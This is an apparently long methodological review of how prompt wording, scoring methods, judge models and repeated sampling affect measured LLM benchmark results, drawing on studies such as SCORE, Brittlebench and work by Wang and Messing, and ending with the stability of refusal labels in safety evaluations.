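In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts, which don't tell the model what kind of answer to give, with complete ones. To classify a film review, a minimal prompt gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was". A complete prompt asks whether the sentiment is negative or positive and tells the model to choose one. They wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for seven datasets and tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. They set the temperature to 0 and scored the models by label probabilities and, separately, by searching the generated text for a label.

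On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by an average of 2–3% across the complete prompts and 20–30% across the minimal ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with the complete prompts, so they mainly reduced how much accuracy depended on wording.

The label probabilities help to explain this. With minimal prompts, they were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, and the most probable tokens were unrelated to the task. Comparing these probabilities still selects a label, but Pecher and colleagues describe the decisions as based on more or less random values. When they searched the generated text for a label instead, minimal prompts often did worse than guessing because the models continued the review.

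All ten complete prompts for MMLU and ARC end with "Answer:", while the minimal ones end in various ways, such as "I think it is" and "Everything points to". Scoring by next-token probability depends heavily on these last words, so some of the complete prompts' stability may come from their shared ending rather than their completeness.

Complete instructions did not always help. They lowered every model's accuracy on AG News, a dataset of news topics, and sometimes did worse on the other classification tasks with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B. Pecher and colleagues found that adding two worked examples per label was the most consistent remedy, especially for instruction-tuned models.

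Pecher and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to predict the correct label from a model's internal activations. On the multiple-choice datasets, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate on average when the model received minimal prompts. This suggests that the incomplete instructions in a minimal prompt make the model process the question less well, which more forgiving scoring could not fix.

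### Objections to the artefact explanation

A judge model may score real failures as correct. The judging prompt that Hua and colleagues print tells the judge to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. That is reasonable for a knowledge test, but a user might not trust a response whose explanation supports a different option. Molfese and colleagues found that models used to extract answers flagged at most 10.9% of responses that contradicted themselves or gave several answers. The extractors sometimes solved the question themselves, which could lead to an unclear response being scored as correct. A judge that is given the correct answer has less need to solve the question, but it could still read that answer into a vague response.

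Format failures also matter when software reads the answer. A program that accepts only "C" may reject a correct answer such as "I would choose Paris". *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Phi-4-Reasoning often repeated its instructions or stopped without an answer in the required format. If one wording of a prompt causes such failures more often than another, the difference matters to the developer, even if the model is equally capable of answering the question with either wording. The prompt can also be at fault. In one case from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a placeholder in the answer template caused four of ten models to give invalid responses, and removing it restored valid responses from all four.

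Whether a format failure should count as an error therefore depends on who or what will read the answer. A benchmark can report the share of unreadable answers separately from the accuracy of the readable ones, but that accuracy can be misleadingly high if a model tends to give unreadable answers to the harder questions.

The judge may itself be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), responding to Hua and colleagues in *JudgeSense*, argue that researchers should measure this sensitivity rather than assume a judge has none. They gave 25 judge models the same items under two wordings of the judging instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each prompt unchanged so that they could subtract the inconsistency that occurs without rewording. Claude Haiku never changed its verdict on a statement when the prompt was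 repeated, but it changed 4.4% of its verdicts when the instructions were reworded.

Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from one to five, 5.7 points for judging factual accuracy, 4.5 points for choosing the better response and 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant passage. These averages cover only the judges considered consistent enough to assess. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent judging prompts led to the same majority preference on eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for another.

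These results don't refute Hua and colleagues' findings. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, whereas the judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested on factual accuracy had to work without one, which is harder. Hua and colleagues also used the same judging instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so poor instructions would probably affect the templates similarly.

Better scoring is also unlikely to remove the accuracy losses that Romanou and colleagues measured in *Brittlebench* when they added typos and similar damage to questions, because Claude's accuracy still fell when they excluded unreadable answers. This is compatible with the results of Hua and colleagues, who changed the instructions and layout but did not add typos to the questions. Scoring explains much of the sensitivity to multiple-choice templates, but there is no evidence that it explains most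 of the sensitivity to misspelled questions.

### What re-scoring cannot settle

Better scoring makes it more accurate to label each answer correct or incorrect, but one greedy answer per template still doesn't show how the probability of a correct answer changed. This is true both for the 27% of questions where correctness changed in the human check and for the 73% where it didn't. Gemma's standard deviation of 0.005 shows that its greedy accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely depended on the template, but its sampled answers might still be less reliable under some templates than others.

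Option probabilities contain some of the missing information, but the usual scoring keeps only the name of the most probable option. For models that answer with a single letter, researchers could report the correct option's probability under each template without extra computation. This would work only if the option letters together had most of the probability, which they did not with the minimal prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested. It also would not work for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of a letter straight after the prompt does little to predict the model's final answer. For those answers, researchers generally have to estimate the probability by running each prompt several times.

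## Repeated runs on questions with one right answer

When a model answers the same factual, mathematical or coding questions several times, many of its answers change, but its average score usually changes very little. Changing the prompt also changes many answers and often shifts the average much more.

### Ten prompts against five seeds

The *SCORE* benchmark, from Nalbandyan and colleagues at NVIDIA, measures the effects of the prompt and of random sampling separately. In one test, a model answers each question under ten different prompts. In another, it answers each question five times under one prompt at temperature 0.7, with a new random seed (the number that starts the software's random number generator) for each run. The researchers tested nine open-weight models on MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options), AGIEval (2,340 questions from exams such as the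 SAT), and MATH (5,000 competition problems).

Each cell below gives the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the consistency rate.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, ten prompts | MMLU-Pro, five seeds | MATH, ten prompts | MATH, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.4 / 79.8% | 0.3 / 83.3% | 4.6 / 69.8% | 0.9 / 68.0% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 18.6 / 70.2% | 0.7 / 76.0% | 2.3 / 69.7% | 0.9 / 68.6% |
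| Qwen2 72B | 12.7 / 72.2% | 0.3 / 86.9% | Misprinted | 1.1 / 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 / 72.0% | 1.5 / 74.8% | 8.0 / 64.6% | 1.4 / 65.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.6 / 70.8% | 0.4 / 79.8% | 4.5 / 50.1% | 1.6 / 48.6% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 9.5 / 53.3% | 0.5 / 63.0% | 2.0 / 48.0% | 0.8 / 48.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 13.1 / 46.7% | 5.1 / 47.2% | 3.2 / 36.9% | 3.4 / 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 / 47.9% | 2.1 / 54.4% | 5.2 / 46.0% | 2.3 / 45.5% |
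| Qwen2 7B | 10.2 / 49.1% | 0.5 / 92.5% | 2.1 / 58.3% | 1.4 / 68.3% |

(The paper's MATH entry for Qwen2 72B gives an average that lies outside its own range.)

Llama 3.1 8B changed many of its answers on MMLU-Pro from seed to seed, but its accuracy changed little. Its consistency rate across seeds was 54.4%, so two runs typically gave different answers to about 5,500 of the 12,032 questions. Only 37.9% of the questions got the same answer from all five seeds. Accuracy ranged from 44.1% to 46.2%, a gap equivalent to about 250 questions. (The paper's text puts the gap at 2.32 points.) The other changes either cancelled out or were switches between two wrong options.

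Random draws cancel like this because an unlucky draw on one question doesn't make an unlucky draw on the next more likely. A prompt can raise or lower accuracy on many questions at once, and then the changes add up.

The option-order test in *SCORE* makes this clearer. The prompt stays fixed, and in each order the right answer has the same letter for every question. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were more consistent across the ten orders (59.6%) than across five runs with different seeds (54.4%), but its accuracy varied five times as much (10.5 points compared with 2.1). A preference for certain letters would produce this pattern, because it would help on every question when the right answer has a favoured letter and hurt on every question when it doesn't. The larger number of orders explains little of the difference, because chance alone would make the range of ten scores only about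 a third wider than the range of five.

On MATH, changing the prompt altered about as many answers as changing the seed. For six of the eight models with usable figures, the two consistency rates are within two percentage points of each other. In the prompt test, 30% of answer pairs disagreed for the most consistent model and 63% for the least consistent. Without the seed test, a reader might have blamed the wording for all of that disagreement.

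The averages on MATH are more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy varied by 8.0 points across prompts and 1.4 across seeds, clear evidence of a prompt effect. For Yi, Qwen2 7B and Mistral Large, however, the gap across prompts was only 2.0 to 2.3 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of up to 2.2 points between the highest and lowest of ten scores on 5,000 questions, so these three models' average scores show little sign of a prompt effect.

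#### Limits of the comparison

One prompt, which tells the model to "reply with only a single letter" and then to conclude with a whole sentence, makes the MMLU-Pro gaps look larger. It lowered accuracy so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, but the appendix ranges used in the table above seem to include it. Without it, the gaps range from 1.3 to 15.2 points across models. Mistral Large's gap falls from 18.6 to 9.3 points, and Yi's from 9.5 to 4.3. Llama 3.1 8B's gap doesn't shrink, so another prompt must have lowered that model's accuracy about as much, unless the published figures are wrong.

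The drop, which Nalbandyan and colleagues call a curious phenomenon, has two likely causes. The prompt discourages the model from reasoning before it answers. The scoring program also searches for the phrase "The best answer is", so it could miss the answer when a model replies with one letter as instructed.

Even without that prompt, the ten prompts differ in more than wording. Four of them ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the fixed prompt in the seed test does not. The prompt test therefore partly measures how much reasoning helps. This may also explain why Qwen2 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro were very consistent across seeds (92.5%) but not across prompts (49.1%). If the model gave its answer letter immediately under the fixed prompt, random sampling had few chances to change the result.

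The two tests also differ in decoding, since Nalbandyan and colleagues describe only the seed test as non-greedy and probably decoded greedily in the prompt test. A fair comparison of the two sources of variation would use the same temperature in both tests and run the model several times under each of the ten prompts. The models are also old, as all were released by 2024.

Mistral Nemo is an exception to the stable averages. On AGIEval, its accuracy ranged from 44.4% to 52.8% across five seeds. If the random draws for different questions were independent, the gap between the best and worst of five runs on 2,340 questions would average at most 2.4 points. The observed gap was 8.4 points, so it must have some other cause. The software may have used the same random numbers for every question within a run, which could raise or lower the whole run's accuracy.

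### Noise from runs and noise from questions

A difference between two average scores is uncertain because of prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is Wang's term for the variation between a model's answers to the same question. It is the same as sampling noise when the answers differ only in their random draws. Data noise comes from testing one set of questions instead of another, equally good set. More runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise, which can be reduced only by adding questions.

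Testing both models on the same questions also helps. If $A$ and $B$ are two models' scores on a question, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. A paired comparison subtracts it, which removes the variation from question difficulty that the models share. An unpaired comparison leaves this variation in because it treats the scores as if each model had answered a different set of questions.

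Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

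Pairing and averaging work best together because they remove different kinds of noise. Once pairing has removed most of the data noise, most of what remains is prediction noise, which averaging reduces.

Wang compared data noise with prediction noise on two other benchmarks. For MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per question from each model. In paired comparisons, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix 500 real software problems, Wang compared two versions of a model trained differently from the same checkpoint. The data noise in that comparison was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 runs per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of that from a single run.

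Wang shows the benefit on the same two versions. With one answer per question, the paired difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. After averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints, the difference was 3.5.

#### From two models to two prompts

These experiments compare models, but nothing in the formula requires $A$ and $B$ to be different models. They can be one model's scores under an original prompt $v$ and an edited prompt $w$. With $K$ runs per question under each prompt, the variance of the measured drop over $N$ questions is

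$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{iv}-p_{iw}) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_i[p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})] + \mathbb{E}_i[p_{iw}(1-p_{iw})]}{K}\right].$$

The term with the variance of $p_{iv}-p_{iw}$ is the data noise. It is zero if the edit changes every question's probability of a correct answer by the same amount, and large if the edit sharply lowers that probability for some questions and doesn't change it for the others. The remaining term is the prediction noise, which shrinks as $K$ grows.

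Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the edit's effect on the probability of a correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.12 under each prompt. With one run per prompt, the standard error of the drop in accuracy is 2.2 points. Ten runs per prompt reduce it to 0.8 points, but more runs cannot reduce it below about 0.45 points.

Repetition should help at least as much when comparing one model's results on original and reworded prompts as when comparing two models, since the same questions are usually hard for a model in either wording. Wang expects larger gains for pairs of similar models, and one model with and without a light edit to the prompt is an extreme case of a similar pair. There is less reason to expect this when the text is heavily damaged, because the damage can make some questions unreadable and barely affect others.

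A drawback of averaging is that it can show a difference that would disappear under majority voting. Wang imagines two models, one right 60% of the time on every question and the other 90%. Their expected accuracies differ by 30 points, but both would score 100% by majority vote over many samples. Likewise, a prompt edit that lowered the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6 on every question would make no difference to someone who takes majority votes.

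#### Why repetition helps less with a single score

A coding experiment seems to contradict Wang. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode. Every model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, usually at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around the median model's score by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that would gain most.

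The main reason for the disagreement is that Zhou and colleagues consider the score of one model. Most of the uncertainty in that score comes from the mix of easy and hard problems, which repetition can't change. Comparing two prompts on the same problems, paired by problem, removes most of that uncertainty, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of what is left. The low temperature also matters, because prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in Wang's comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

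The two prompts produced similar ratios of run noise to problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether either prompt led to better code, because they estimate that 99 problems with five runs each can't reliably detect a prompt effect smaller than about five points.

### The prompt's share of the variance on MMLU

Separating a prompt's general effect from its effects on particular questions takes repeated runs under several prompts. Messing (2026) did this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using 200 MMLU questions, three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1), three temperatures and eight runs per condition. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the prompt variants by rephrasing one instruction.

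The April 2026 version of the paper uses five variants, for 72,000 answers in total. The middle column of the table below groups its results into four sources of variance in whether a single answer is right, leaving out the small difference between the models' average scores. The last column applies Messing's formula for the variance of an average to the same figures, for one model's score on 200 questions with one prompt and one run.

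| Source | Share of the variance of a single answer | Share of the variance of a 200-question score |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions are harder, for all models or for one | 70% | 14% |
| A prompt raises or lowers scores generally, for all models or for one | 2% | 80% |
| A prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others | 8% | 2% |
| Variation between runs, and anything left over | 20% | 4% |

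The shares differ so much because averaging over 200 questions divides most of the variance by 200, but not the variance from a general prompt effect. A prompt that lowers a model's score by three points does so by about the same amount however many questions there are. In these data, the general prompt effect therefore explains very little of whether one answer is right or wrong, but it is the main reason the score might have come out differently.

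The 80% probably reflects one variant, which caused some answers to be cut off. Messing excludes it in the latest version of the paper. Across the remaining four variants, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated mean. That share rises to 70% if the excluded variant is included and its cut-off answers count as wrong.

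A cut-off answer is a real failure for someone who uses that prompt with that length limit, but raising the limit might fix it, and the failure is little evidence of whether the model understood the question. The jump from 2.7% to 70% also shows how much one variant can change a variance share when there are only four or five variants. Messing treats the estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound because one model wrote the rephrasings, which are probably more alike than prompts by different people would be.

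#### Comparison with Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to prompt edits. This doesn't conflict with Messing's 2.7%, which is a share of the variance of an average score, because their figure is a share of the variance in whether single answers are right. An edit that makes 500 answers wrong and 500 others right adds a lot to the variance of single answers but doesn't change the average.

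Romanou and colleagues also had only one run per condition, so any variation between runs counts towards the prompt's share. Treating Messing's April figures the same way would combine the 2%, 8% and 20% in the table into a prompt share of 30%, although the identified prompt effects come to only 10%. The true share could be somewhat higher than 10%, because Messing's equation has no term for a wording that affects one model on one question, so any such effect is counted in the 20% along with the variation between runs.

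Differences in the edits and models may explain the remaining gap between 30% and more than half. Romanou and colleagues added frequent typos to the questions and padded the prompts with quotation marks, while Messing only rephrased the instruction. Six of the eight models in *Brittlebench* are open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and some lost many points to padding. For the two commercial models, prompt edits accounted for over 25% of the variance across six benchmarks, which is much closer to 30%. No experiment has yet tested both sets of edits on the same models with repeated runs, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

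#### Prompt effects that cancel out

A prompt's wording can have large effects on particular questions even when the average doesn't change. A technical report from Wharton compares prompts that begin with "Please" with prompts that begin with "I order". On single questions, the choice shifted GPT-4o's performance by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the shifts balanced out over the whole dataset.

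The 60-point figure is an extreme from a list of the ten largest differences in each direction, and selecting the largest differences exaggerates them somewhat. All 20 were statistically significant at the 1% level, but without a correction for the number of questions tested. Even so, repeated testing can reveal sensitivity that an average across questions hides. A company that asks a model the same question thousands of times could not ignore the difference between "Please" and "I order", even though it would matter little across thousands of varied questions.

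### Newer models and reasoning models

None of Messing's three models writes a long chain of thought before answering, and Messing lists the extra variation from such reasoning as a problem for future work. The evidence on current reasoning models comes from smaller experiments, most of which used repeated runs to check some other result.

*Scientific Agents* (2026) comes closest to a repeated test of a prompt effect. It compares system prompts that give a model a scientific profession with a baseline prompt. On 280 difficult questions from SuperGPQA, the profession prompt changed accuracy by +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points in three runs. A single run could therefore have suggested a small benefit or none. The average is 0.7 points with a standard error of about 0.5, so even three runs don't show that the prompt helped. The provider returned reasoning tokens even when the researchers requested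 minimal thinking, so they couldn't test whether the prompt matters more when the model doesn't reason.

*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, reports three runs for each of 18 combinations of model and condition. The pooled standard deviation between runs was 0.70 points, and the paper treats differences of less than 1.93 points between single runs as no change. The noise ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another.

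A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough. Among 18 such estimates, the largest would typically be eight or nine times the smallest even if the true noise were the same everywhere. But chance is unlikely to explain a value as high as 2.47, and Kimi K3 was the noisiest model in every condition. The combination with that value contributes about 70% of the pooled variance, and without it the pooled standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. The 1.93-point threshold is therefore too strict for most combinations and far too lenient for the noisiest, where two single runs would have to differ by almost seven points.

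Using the results for each question would give a better estimate of the noise from the same runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from question-level results had about 1/500 of the variance of the estimate from the five total scores.

Scores were very stable in a simpler multiple-choice test. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs for each combination of model and prompt on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The standard deviation between runs was 0.10 to 0.58 points, and the models' ranking was stable. As in *SCORE*, individual answers may still have changed between runs even though the totals were stable.

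Long coding tasks are much less repeatable, even at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests AI agents that build websites, with and without a simulated user who gives feedback after a failed first attempt. The first attempts take place before any feedback, so they amount to two runs of the same test. Between these runs, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail with the coding model M2.7, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. On one project, GLM-5's pass rate fell from 60% to 25%.

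A single-run prompt test on these tasks would record changes in about 12% of the results even if the edit had no effect.

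## Repeated runs on open-ended and judged answers

When many answers are acceptable, one run of each prompt can be enough to detect a large change in the instructions but is usually not enough to detect a small one. The score may also depend heavily on the judge that assigns it, and rerunning the tested model doesn't reveal that.

### Twelve thousand answers to one creative task

To measure how much answers vary, Haase and colleagues in December 2025 asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, a version of a standard creativity test. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model at the default settings. A program rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and an answer's score was the average rating of its ideas. They also counted the ideas in each answer.

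Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was "the most creative person on the planet" or warning it against generic ideas. Only four made minor edits to the baseline prompt, by rephrasing it, reordering it, banning titles and colons, or adding typos. The appendix gives the mean and standard deviation for each model and prompt, so readers can split the variance again using only the baseline and these four edits.

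| Source of variance | Originality, all ten prompts | Originality, baseline and minor edits | Number of ideas, all ten prompts | Number of ideas, baseline and minor edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 67% | 51.25% | 62% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 10% | 4.22% | Under 1% |
| Prompt suits some models better than others | 12.07% | 6% | 10.8% | 5% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 18% | 33.70% | 33% |

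Most of the prompt's 36% share therefore comes from the strategies. Three of them raised average originality from 3.49 to between 3.81 and 3.89, but they did so by changing the kind of answer requested, which robustness benchmarks are designed to avoid.

Even the 10% for minor edits is probably too high. The rephrased prompt includes a request for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas", and the reordered one adds a request for inventive uses. The rephrased prompt raised the average for all 12 models, by 0.06 to 0.21 points, which chance can't explain with 100 runs per prompt. Haase and colleagues nevertheless describe the minor edits as on a par with the baseline.

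In a comparison of only the baseline, the typos and the ban on titles and colons, the general effect of the prompt disappears, but about 8% of the variance still comes from edits that suit some models better than others. The ban lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average by 0.21 points and raised GPT 5.2's by 0.15. Typos changed no model's average by more than 0.05.

These shares include the differences between models, which are irrelevant to someone testing how one model responds to different prompts. When those differences are excluded, the ten prompts account for about 82% of the variance in originality and repeated runs for 18%. With only the baseline and the four minor edits, prompts account for 47% and repeated runs for 53%. With only typos and the formatting ban, the figures are about 28% and 72%. Depending on which prompts are included, the same experiment can make prompts look four times as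 important as chance or less than half as important.

#### What one run would have shown

The appendix also lets readers estimate how often one run of the baseline and one run of another prompt would differ in the right direction. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is only a rough approximation for the number of ideas.

| Comparison with the baseline | True difference | Standard deviation of a one-run difference | Chance of the right direction |
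|---|---|---|---|
| Creative persona, Grok 4.1, originality | +0.87 | 0.17 | Over 99.9% |
| Rephrased prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, originality | +0.21 | 0.10 | 98% |
| Typos, Mistral Nemo, originality | +0.05 | 0.18 | 61% |
| No titles or colons, GPT 5.1, number of ideas | −90 | 145 | 73% |

Typos affected Mistral Nemo more than any other model, yet a single comparison would be little better than chance at detecting the effect. The persona's effect on Grok is so large that detecting it would hardly require repeated runs.

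Even a big difference in the number of ideas can be hard to see in one run. GPT 5.1 averaged 216 ideas under the baseline, with a standard deviation of 132. This model accounts for about 61% of the variance between runs in the number of ideas, and together with the two versions of Qwen 3 it accounts for 93%. The 33.70% share is therefore a poor guide to the other nine models.

Originality scores vary less between runs partly because each score is an average over the ideas in an answer. Answers contained about 48 ideas on average, so unusually good and bad ideas partly cancelled out. A test that asked for one idea at a time would probably show much more variation.

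#### How far the result carries over

Haase and colleagues used only one object, so their experiment can't show whether a prompt that works for a bottle also works for a brick. It also can't measure variation between items, which was the largest source of variance in Messing's MMLU experiment. With 500 objects and one run each, the noise in the mean would be about 22 times smaller than in a single answer. The task allows an unusually wide range of answers, and Haase and colleagues expect the shares of variance to differ for code and maths.

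They confuse variation between prompts with variation between runs when they advise which models need more runs. They warn that a single sample of Grok 4.1 carries a high risk of misranking it, because its rank changed greatly from prompt to prompt. But those ranks use averages over 100 runs, which remove most of the sampling noise. Grok's originality varied about as much between runs as that of Gemini 3 Pro, whose rank was very stable. Ranking Grok reliably would require more prompts, not just more runs.

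### Longer free-form answers

In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models describe imaginary alien creatures, with 30 runs for each of six prompts at temperature 1. Three judge models count how many of ten features, such as the creature's senses or way of moving, differ in kind from those of Earth animals. Average scores ranged from 3.28 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.55 for Ministral 3 14B. The scores were sensitive to paraphrasing, so the benchmark averages over several prompts.

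The published confidence intervals suggest that a single description's score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 to 2.8 points, including differences between the six prompts. With one description each from the best and worst models, each under a randomly chosen prompt, the worst model would score higher roughly one time in five. Differences between two wordings are likely to be smaller than the gap between these models, so comparing wordings with one description each would be even less reliable.

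Advice in a crisis is also open-ended, though users may want it to be consistent. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked models what a president should do in a fictional confrontation over Taiwan. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical texts and 1 usually means unrelated ones. They compared 20 runs of one prompt at temperature 1 with answers to 20 equivalent prompts at temperature 0.

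For the four OpenAI models compared, all now old, rewording the prompt caused less variation than repeating it at temperature 1. Rewording caused about as much variation as repetition at temperature 0.2, or less for GPT-4. These results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most models. Prompts that changed the crisis, the country being advised or the model's role had the larger effects.

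The experiment used temperature 0 for the reworded prompts, so it didn't measure how rewording changes the range of advice a model gives when it samples. If it had instead used one sampled answer per wording at temperature 1, most of the variation between answers would probably have come from sampling.

### Survey answers and beliefs

Researchers also give models questions from opinion surveys and treat the answers as evidence of the models' values. These questions may have only a few answer options, but no option is correct. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten such questions, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. For each model and question, they measured one standard deviation over ten random seeds with the same prompt, and another over 30 prompts that varied the tone and the description of the respondent.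 They divided the sum of the two by the standard deviation between the models' average answers.

This ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 valid pairs of model and question, or 42%. In those cases, one answer is a weak basis for claiming that a model's values differ from those of other models. An average over many answers could still be informative, because averaging reduces noise in a way the ratio doesn't account for. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the standard deviations also gives a higher figure than combining them as independent sources of noise would.

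They only partly separated sampling noise from the prompt effect. The nine open-weight models answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0 and the repeated prompt at temperature 1. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used their default temperature for both, so these two models' variation across prompts includes sampling noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no seed setting, and the method counts its noise as zero on every question.

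In just over half of the open-weight models' 87 valid pairs, answers varied more across repeated runs than across reworded prompts, and in about a fifth they varied less. But this comparison is biased against finding a prompt effect, because greedy decoding hides any change in probability that leaves the most likely answer in place. For example, Phi-3 Mini gave the same greedy answer to the happiness question under all 30 prompts, although its sampled answers varied. Its probabilities may still have changed considerably from prompt to prompt.

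The choice of reference answer can also exaggerate sensitivity. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude how justifiable homosexuality is, its answers to 25 of the 29 other prompts differed from its answer to the reference prompt. The reference answer may have been the unusual one, so this count may overstate how unstable Claude's answers are. Comparing every pair of answers would avoid giving one prompt this much influence.

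#### Objective and belief-style questions

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of questions with right answers and three sets about opinions or values. Four families of models gave one answer per prompt variant at temperature 0. The consistency score is the share of a question's variants that produce its most common answer, averaged over questions. It was 0.849 for questions with right answers and 0.787 for those about opinions or values.

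The size of the gap depended strongly on the edit:

| Edit | Objective questions | Belief-style questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
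| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Belief-style answers were much more sensitive to presentation but hardly more sensitive to spelling or word choice. The figures for option order may be unreliable. Even the 0.485 for objective questions is surprisingly low, since Llama 3.1 8B was more consistent across option orders in *SCORE*, which used harder questions. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options, but they don't describe doing the same after shuffling. If they compared letters instead of options, a model that always chose the same option would appear inconsistent. Without the option-order results, the overall gap falls from 6.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

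The experiment doesn't measure sampling noise. Temperature 0 avoids most of it, but near ties between answers could still explain part of the gap. A model may be almost equally likely to agree or disagree with an opinion, but it usually favours one answer more clearly when a question has a well-known right answer. Repeated sampling would show whether the edits change the probabilities more for belief-style questions or only reverse more near ties.

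#### Averages over many simulated respondents

A single run per person can be adequate when a study averages over many simulated people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs per profile at temperature 0.2 for models that answer survey questions as people with given profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same answers each time, but GPT-5.4-mini was much less consistent. On one question, its agreement between runs was 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

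Despite this, with only one run per person, all 24 comparisons of how well different prompts reproduced the distribution of answers kept the same direction on average. That average is over 500 random selections of runs, so some of the smaller differences may still have reversed in individual selections.

### Refusals and misalignment tests

Safety evaluations often reduce a long answer to a label, such as whether the model refused a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

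Larsen didn't reword the requests, so the experiment shows how many changes a rewording test might record by chance. At temperature 1, the five runs of Llama 3.1 8B received more than one label on 23.6% of requests. On average, the most common label covered 92.6% of a request's runs, so two runs would receive different labels between 10% and 15% of the time. A rewording test with one run per wording would therefore find changes in at least a tenth of these requests even if the wording had no effect.

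The changes were concentrated on borderline requests. Across all the temperatures, 89% of the copyright-related requests had fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 runs in agreement, while none of the self-harm requests did. One run is therefore a much better guide to how a model handles clear requests than borderline ones, and an average refusal rate does not show this difference.

Larsen recommends one run for greedy decoding because a single greedy run of Llama matched the majority label of five greedy runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because each run counts toward the majority it is compared with. More importantly, the 98.7% shows that the greedy label is repeatable, but not that it matches the label the model usually gets when it samples.

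Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text in all five greedy runs for 154 requests, but the judge labeled the five copies inconsistently for nine of those requests.

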